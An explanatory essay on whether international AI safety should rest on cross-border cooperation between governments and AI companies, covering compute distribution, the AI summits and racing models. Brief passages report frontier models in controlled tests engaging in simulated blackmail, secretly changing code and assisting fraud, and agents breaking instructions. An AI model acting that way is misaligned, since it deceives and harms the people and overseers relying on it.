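# Whether international AI safety should rely on collaboration between governments and companies across borders

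## What is being asked, and who would have to cooperate

International AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm in any country, including countries that had no part in building them. Since 2023, governments and companies have worked on it together through summits, public pledges and joint tests of new models. People disagree about how far safety can rely on this joint work. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable models. Most other countries use those models but have little or no authority over the companies.

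### The models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may qualify one year but not the next. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a 40-member panel that the General Assembly established, uses "frontier" in this sense. A US executive order of June 2026 refers to "covered frontier models", though officials use a classified process to decide which models count, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

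Developers increasingly offer these models as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The two kinds of danger are misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when people use a model to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The United Nations panel says that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence is growing that they already break them in some cases.

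Few frontier AI developers are universities or ministries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 "notable" models for 2025, a wider class than frontier models, and attributes 87 of them to industry and one to academia. It counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The UN panel's figures, published in July 2026, are somewhat higher (59 American, 35 Chinese, 13 from everywhere else) but similarly distributed.

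Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the top of the field as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also training their own models in the United States. China has far more developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others maintain their own model families. Companies from unexpected industries are also joining them. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul counts this dispersion mostly as a competitive strength, but it also makes a safety agreement harder to negotiate. An agreement signed by the three leading American companies would cover most of the frontier, but covering China would require a long list of signatories unless Beijing bound all its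 companies at once.

On a strict reading, China has no frontier developer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one capabilities index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. It finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average and never less than four. The size of the gap varies with the measure used. Stanford HAI put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index whose publisher had recently changed its method.

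Even with a seven-month lag, China is central to the question because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor how people use it or stop them from misusing it. If the average lag holds, a precaution that only American developers take would keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available for about seven months. This estimate is rough because the lag is based on a general index, and the gap may be larger or smaller in the skills that matter most, such as hacking.

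### Who has the computing power

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, so where those chips are and who owns them show who could build one. Published shares differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent estimate, from October 2026, of where the world's AI computing power is located, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers ownership. The split of 75% and 15% that the UN panel and many newspapers repeat is older, and matches the figures for the 500 machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

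| What the figure counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power by where it ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10%, including chips made in China | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of 500 large AI supercomputers, spring 2025 | about 75% | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

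The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and neither amount is trivial. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That much uncertainty could make it hard to police an agreement by counting chips.

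OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. These cloud companies are therefore involved too, since they could in principle see or stop a large training run in their data centers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. But a few places outside the two leading countries each control an indispensable step in chipmaking. The UN panel names ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, among suppliers with 80% or more of their markets. Neither firm trains frontier models, but an agreement that relied on controlling chips would need their governments' cooperation.

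### How harm reaches a country with no say

A developer answers first to the courts and regulators of its home country, but its model is available almost everywhere. Customers abroad can use it over the internet, anyone can copy it if the weights are open, and an agent can act on any computer it can connect to, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed. Kenya's government can ban a product at home or set conditions for its sale, but it has no practical way to make a company in California hand over internal test results or halt a training run.

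Most countries could do little with the test results anyway. The United Nations panel reports that most member states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It also reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A developer that tests its safeguards mainly in English can therefore miss failures that users in other countries will soon encounter.

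### Four possible foundations

**Agreements between states alone** would leave companies to obey whatever their governments agree. Such agreements appeal because a state can bind every company under its jurisdiction, including those that would never volunteer. There are two small precedents. In late 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons over to AI, as Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, recalls in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. In July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Chatham House, the British policy institute, doubts that the United States and China, the two decisive states, will jointly bind their companies. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty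 when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training.

**One jurisdiction's law** needs no foreign consent. The European Union has its AI Act, but few frontier developers are European, and Chatham House observes that other countries have not followed the EU's lead as Brussels had hoped. American law would have more effect because it would cover the companies at the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. In its account, Chinese developers keep up by learning from the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already proven, which saves time and computing power. Suppose learning from American companies gives them six months of progress. If American companies then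 delayed each new model by six months for extra safety tests, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more cautious about acting alone. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Which position is right depends on how much of China's progress relies on America's. ChinaTalk puts China's present lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow so closely. Even if that is right, it concerns only the balance between two countries. People elsewhere would still depend on American legislators to care about harm abroad, and federal policy has so far not moved in that direction. The June order expressly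 disclaims any mandatory licensing of models.

**Companies' own rules** can change quickly, without legislation. Most take the form of a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Miailhe finds that nine of twelve leading companies have set such levels, and the UN panel confirms that some developers have restricted models that crossed them. But each company sets its own levels, and no outsider verifies them. Competition makes this worse by creating a coordination problem, in which all developers might be better off if they all tested for longer, but any developer that does so alone falls behind the rest.

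**Joint work of governments and companies across borders** is the remaining foundation. It includes summits, promises that companies make to several governments at once, tests of AI models by government institutes, and cross-border incident reporting, which means telling authorities, other companies or other states that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. In June 2026 France seated executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others with the leaders of the G7, the group of large, rich democracies. Testing crosses a border when, say, a British institute tests an American model. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with five developers, but most of these are companies that the US government could regulate anyway.

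### What each side has and the other lacks

Companies have the models, most of the people who understand them, and the money. When the British government announced its testing institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which is less than major developers spend in a week, according to Chatham House. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. The gap in knowledge may matter more than the gap in money. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel. Drugs and aircraft undergo standardised testing by someone other than the developer. The panel finds that AI has no equivalent, so assurance of its safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Developers are also disclosing less. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI lists, 80 were released without their training code.

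No company has power over its rivals. Anthropic cannot make Google, let alone DeepSeek, delay a release, and it has no lawful way to find out what either is secretly training. Governments have legal power and intelligence services. The June order makes the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, one of the bodies leading on early access to new models. Governments can also constrain developers abroad without their consent. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent capacity to Chinese customers, the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) delayed its releases because it was short of chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

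Governments do not yet have some of this power. Chatham House argues that they currently lack the legal authority, computers and staff to evaluate private models independently or to compel full disclosure. A legislature can create the authority by passing a law, but getting the staff and computers takes longer. Until they are in place, governments must rely largely on the company that built a model to learn what it can do. This is the most straightforward argument for joint work, and it applies even to governments that intend to legislate.

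### Two strengths of "rely on"

Relying on cooperation between governments and companies across borders can mean treating it as one of several ways to make AI safer. Joint testing is then worthwhile if it finds flaws that the developer missed or teaches a government enough to write a better law, even if it would not stop a determined company. This limited reliance still carries a risk, because a government can cite a signed pledge as a reason to delay legislation.

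Under the stronger meaning, cooperation is the main safeguard, so it has to hold even when a developer is about to release something dangerous and would lose a great deal by waiting. Good will and useful exchanges of data are not enough for that. The arrangement must bind parties that regret joining, and it must still work when some capable developers have never joined. Evidence that cooperation is useful does not show that it can meet these requirements.

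Miailhe, who argues for joint work, wants voluntary steps now to lead to binding rules later, and cites the ozone layer as a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 provided common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole seven weeks later, and in 1987 governments agreed to the binding Montreal Protocol. The precedent is encouraging, but scientists could measure the ozone layer without a chemical company's permission, whereas the companies that sell frontier models hold much of the evidence about them.

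### Five questions for every case

Whether cooperation deserves either kind of reliance depends on its record, and the same five questions apply to each attempt.

1. **Who took part?** A long list of signatories can still lack the three or four companies whose models matter most.
2. **What did they promise?** A promise to do a stated thing by a stated date can fail visibly, and a promise to "work together" cannot. The June order offers a borderline example. It provides for "up to" 30 days of government access before release, which a developer could apparently satisfy with one.
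3. **Who can check it?** Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. It may consist of inspection, independent evaluation or intelligence, or of nothing beyond the company's own account.
4. **What follows a breach?** The answer can be a fine or exclusion from a market. For a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces, it is usually embarrassment at most.
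5. **Who stayed out?** An absent country with no developers may lose a say in its own protection. An absent developer near the frontier can undo what the others agreed, and the others know this when they decide how much to promise.

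## The view that the hard problem lies between people

Cooperation across borders can do more for AI safety if the danger comes mainly from how people and organisations treat one another than if it comes mainly from the technology. Several writers hold that the hard problem lies between people, but they differ on which people. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, fears those who will use AI to hurt others. The historian Yuval Noah Harari blames distrust among the rivals who are building it. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks the public has lost control of the companies. These problems call for different remedies, and a summit can supply only some of them.

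### People who use AI against other people

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, responded to the alarm that followed. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. If he is wrong, he expects people to fight back with other powerful AIs on their side. He worries much more about humans who train AI for destructive missions or send it on them. Franzen still sees great value in international agreements and in cooperation among companies. But he counts governments among the possible culprits, and says the Trump administration has provided the clearest evidence of the danger.

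Franzen's case against the other danger, misalignment, is weaker. He gives no strong reason to think that an intelligent AI would care about people. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, frontier models engaged in simulated blackmail, secretly changed code and assisted fraud. These tests don't show what a far more capable model would do, but they make it hard to assume that intelligence leads to good conduct. Franzen's second line of defence depends on AIs that reliably side with humans, so it assumes that someone has already solved the technical problem of alignment.

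Misuse is a serious danger that better engineering would not remove, because a model that did exactly what its user wanted would greatly help a criminal.

### Rivals who do not trust each other

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk given at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2025, Harari describes two questions he routinely puts to the people who lead AI development. He first asks why they are moving so fast. Almost all of them say they would prefer to go slowly and invest more in safety, but their competitors would not slow down and the most ruthless would win. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, meaning AI far more capable than people, the same people say they could.

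Harari calls this the paradox of trust. Humans have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI, yet these developers find the AI easier to trust. He wants people to build more trust among themselves before anyone builds superintelligence. In an interview with Morning Calm (2025), Korean Air's magazine, he said that the priority was restoring trust among the technology companies.

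Harari describes AI as an alien agent, unpredictable and untrustworthy. His claim is about which problem to tackle first, not whether AI is dangerous.

His evidence is a set of private conversations with people he does not name. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari* interview, he said that competitors each claim they would slow down if the others did. That is easy to say and may be an excuse. If they all mean it, they have a coordination problem, and learning each other's intentions could help them solve it. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point out that every company in a race can consider itself responsible even when the race as a whole is not. But if some companies would go fast whatever the others did, getting to know each other better will not solve much.

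### Companies that the public does not control

Spielkamp was responding to a September 2026 declaration in which a group of heads of government called for international safeguards. In an agency report on cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, he said politicians overlook that people are losing control of the firms that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. The European Union and the US government could act at once, he said, by enforcing existing European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected the irresponsible conduct to end quickly if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

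Others share his diagnosis for different reasons. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, considers concentrated corporate control as dangerous as the recent hacks by AI agents. An agent that knows its user's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot, which gives its maker more power. Sharma and Monalisa worry more about the state. Governments increasingly see, classify and sometimes coerce people through privately built systems, while companies that compete for capital decide how fast AI advances.

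Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that American law regulate large developers as organisations, much as it regulates banks and insurers. They argue that rules covering particular models quickly become outdated, partly because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it.

Spielkamp's plan needs no treaty, so it is a real alternative to joint work between governments and companies. He is confident it would work, but this is untested. Hacking laws generally punish deliberate intrusion, and a developer whose agent broke into a computer may not have intended it to. A court in Berlin or San Francisco also can't easily imprison an executive in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters.

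### What the models of racing find

More than a decade before Harari's talk, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the same worry mathematically. In the model, *n* developers compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A developer's score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

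A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. A developer that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s × e*, so the expected gain is *εse/µ*. Against that, the developer had one chance in *n* of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε/n*. Gain and cost balance at

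*s = µ/(en)*,

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. More rivals or more enmity push safety down.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable developer always wins, but its safety is only its lead over the second divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks. In a third case, each developer knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 2, an arbitrary value, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

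| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The directions of these effects are informative, though the percentages are not forecasts. More rivals and more enmity usually raise the risk, as expected. So does more information, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for developers to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. When they know only their own and skill counts for a great deal, extra developers reduce the risk, because only weak developers cut corners and a weak one becomes less likely to win.

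Diplomats can work to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. The result about information is harder to reconcile with international cooperation, since joint tests and public rankings show who is ahead. But the model covers only what developers know about each other's capabilities, and learning about each other's precautions could reassure them. Secrecy also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues concede that it can obstruct trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

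Later models replace the single race with many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose in each round between safe and unsafe work, and the safe choice costs more and takes longer. The risk of a setback falls mainly on the developer that cuts corners, whereas in the older model a disaster ruins everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others find out about the unsafe work, in which case nobody adopts the product and its maker earns nothing. Exposure then penalises unsafe work, provided that customers can recognise it and care enough to leave.

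*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tested such a race with human participants. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Taste for risk alone did not explain their choices. The participants were not running AI companies, so the result is only suggestive, but if the leading developers design an agreement, the developers behind them may be the hardest to keep in it.

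A more basic objection is that racing may not benefit those who race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that on the usual assumptions each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but they dispute those assumptions. They argue that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how much one side's racing provokes the other to race. If they are right, good evidence and argument could slow developers down without any penalty.

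### When trust is enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, offer a simpler way to see what would have to change. They name five things that make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety:

- confidence that the others will cooperate
- a large gain when everyone does
- a small loss from being the only one
- a small gain from exploiting the others' caution
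- a large loss when nobody cooperates.

The first is trust. The other four are payoffs.

An example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. The expected payoff is then 4*p* for being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, for going fast. Being careful is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. Both developers most prefer the outcome in which both are careful, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will be. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is the situation that Harari's remedy fits, and a summit could solve it if the participants left sufficiently convinced of each other's intentions.

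If the payoff for being the only fast developer rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first to release a new model captures most of the market, going fast pays 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Being careful would pay as much only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer certain that its rival will be careful earns more by going fast, so more trust does not help. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers go fast and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both were careful.

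A penalty for going fast can change that. If *E* is the expected penalty, being careful is at least as good as going fast when 4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2 − *E*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2 − *E*. At *E* = 1.5, a developer needs only a 1/2 chance that its rival is careful. At *E* = 2, being careful is at least as good at any *p*. A moderate penalty therefore turns the dilemma back into a stag hunt, in which trust is useful again, and a larger one makes trust unnecessary.

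The expected penalty, *E*, is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so verification matters as much as the size of the punishment. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the punishment must be 8 for *E* to equal 2.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whom it covers. Suppose the United States imposes an expected penalty of 3 on its own developer and China imposes none. The American developer will be careful, and the Chinese developer knows it. In the stag hunt, the Chinese developer will then be careful too, since it gets 4 for doing so and only 3 for going fast. In the prisoner's dilemma, it will go fast because that gets it 5, and the American developer will get 0. ChinaTalk and Dario Amodei disagree over whether America can safely slow down alone, partly because they disagree about which game the developers are in. If Chinese developers depend on American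 progress as heavily as ChinaTalk believes, they have less to gain from going fast alone.

Real developers also meet more than once. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast for good. The first to go fast gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Even without a penalty, neither gains overall by going fast first if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This strategy works only if each can see what the other did. Askell and colleagues generally expect repeated games to be easier to solve, but they warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round.

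A summit can raise *p* and correct mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, for instance by persuading a company that an unsafe release would hurt it more than it had assumed. A communiqué can't impose *E*, though it may lead to a law that does. Askell and colleagues argue that law and liability have imposed much of *E* in other industries, and they think this is the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety even though they benefit from speed. They doubt that AI companies face such strong pressure. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

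Two American schemes of self-regulation offer some evidence for the same conclusion. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a poorer reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear plant operators inspect one another. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. Two cases can't prove this, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. AI is harder to regulate in this way because companies can generally move to another country if one government's rules become too strict.

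### When care is not enough

All of this assumes that precautions can prevent a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that takes full precautions never causes one, but nobody has shown that such precautions exist for superintelligence.

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Exame's *Cientista do Claude diz que IA pode acabar com a humanidade* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it. An hour later he added that he considered the risk from current models low. He was concerned about superintelligence arising from AI self-improvement, which he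 said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. His statement that there is no plan deserves more weight than the 10% figure, which is a personal guess, because he would probably know of a plan and his employer has little to gain from the admission.

Developers that cooperated perfectly and trusted each other completely could still build a misaligned model, even after running every test they knew how to run. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI go further in a memo quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

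Defenders of cooperation reply that it gives developers more time to make AI safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that two teams in a race may both know that alignment is difficult and still move people and money away from safety to beat each other, which makes it more likely that one of them releases a misaligned system without realising it is misaligned. An agreement could free those resources for safety work, which is essentially why Amodei wants AI progress to slow "enough for safety to keep up", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

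The reply is sound but limited, because time helps only if developers use it for alignment, and nobody knows how much they need. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's premise that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If the pessimists are right, cooperation becomes more important and harder. The safe course would then be for nobody to build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely, and a single developer that went ahead anyway could make the others' restraint useless.

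Franzen's version fails as a general account because his defence against hostile AI depends on alignment, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Spielkamp is right that companies respond to penalties but wrong to treat the technology as a side issue. Harari's version holds up best, but it needs one amendment. Developers have an unsolved technical problem, and competition leaves them too little time to work on it. They race partly because they distrust each other, and partly because a developer may profit from moving fast even when it trusts its rivals. Only an arrangement that changes those profits can address the second reason.

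## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Harari wants rival developers to trust one another before anyone builds superintelligence, and the AI summits are the most direct attempt to build that trust. Since November 2023, four governments in turn have invited ministers, company heads and researchers to a few days of talks that end in a joint text. G7 leaders also met AI executives over lunch at Évian in June 2026, outside the summit series. None of the texts from the five meetings is legally binding.

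| Meeting | Main text | Who backed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US, Britain |
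| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US and China | – |
| Évian, June 2026 | G7 leaders' statements | The seven members; Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the economic statement | China, which is not a member |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. About 150 people came, including ministers, company heads, academics and civil society leaders, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could do serious harm, said that its developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and resolved to study the risks together, but they set no limits on any model.

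China's signature was the main diplomatic success. On the second day, however, Britain met without China, inviting only the leading developers and a smaller group of governments it considered like-minded. Those present agreed that governments should test new models before release. A week later, Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China had also joined this commitment, but the British chair attributed the commitment only to "a number of countries".

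Participants discussed much stricter measures than they signed. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that governments presume some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe, with certain "gates" to pass before deployment. Some participants also proposed that governments test models early in training, set standards for how often a system may fail, and require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The chair deferred these ideas to the summits in South Korea and France. No later summit has turned any of them into an obligation.

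Three things survive from Bletchley: the British testing institute, an international scientific report and the summit series. Britain could have founded the institute without a summit, but the report needed other governments to nominate experts and accept a common chair.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video, and ministers met in person the next day. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the main results were that the EU and ten other countries agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, and that technology companies promised to manage risks better and be more open about them. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting, but China did not sign the statement.

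The ministers in Seoul came closer than those at any other summit to accepting a task they could be seen to fail. They agreed to work towards the summit in France on shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe danger unless its developer took precautions. The French hosts produced a text that contained no thresholds. The network of institutes and the companies' promises have lasted longer than the work on thresholds.

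### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit with India as co-chair and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". Much of the programme covered jobs, culture, energy and public services. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement that was mostly about narrowing digital divides and making AI open, ethical and environmentally sustainable. It placed no obligations on developers or on the governments that signed it.

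The United States and Britain still refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech to the summit, warning that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, later described the speech as an effort to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. A British government spokesperson instead said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following Washington.

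The two governments refused for opposing reasons. Washington objected to an agenda of caution and regulation, while London said it wanted firmer treatment of security and governance, so France could hardly have satisfied both by redrafting. Dario Amodei, whose company wanted more attention to the risks, called the summit a missed opportunity.

Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The main body created at the summit is Current AI, a foundation that began with $400 million in pledges. It funds AI projects in the public interest, work that has little to do with checking frontier models.

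### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit ran for five days, and the organisers kept the accompanying trade exhibition open for a sixth. Fortune (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The declaration came out a day late, on Saturday evening. ThePrint (2026) reported that the signatories included the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The number of signatories has since grown to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

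The declaration has seven headings, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*. They cover access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, and secure and trusted AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found that the declaration contains voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities across countries, but no concrete commitments.

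In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) stated the American position: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the interests of particular people, and that bureaucracy and central control would hold back adoption. In his view, a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments could use safety as an excuse for tyrannical control. He said the administration did want national legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

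Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, though he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He had come partly to sell American AI systems to foreign governments, and he offered them help with financing from American development agencies and the World Bank, as well as a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help put the systems to use.

The United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same week. It could do so with little contradiction while still rejecting global governance, because the signatories expressly respected national sovereignty and gave no international body any power over AI.

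### Évian, June 2026

The G7's lunch in Évian on 17 June was much smaller. The leaders were joined by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) counts it as only the second formal session that G7 leaders have held with business, after a meeting with internet companies at Deauville in 2011.

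Five days earlier the American government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic took both offline worldwide. As Newsday (2026) reported, Macron was glad that American officials recognised the possible dangers of such models but called their response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself.

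Altman asked the leaders for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse risks impartially and help nations cooperate. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said afterwards that several proposals had come up and that the consensus was "we need something".

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) gives AI one paragraph. It asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with technology companies, and asks an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The leaders' other declarations treat AI mainly as a danger to children. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily report on their safety practices, even though the G7 had updated it weeks earlier.

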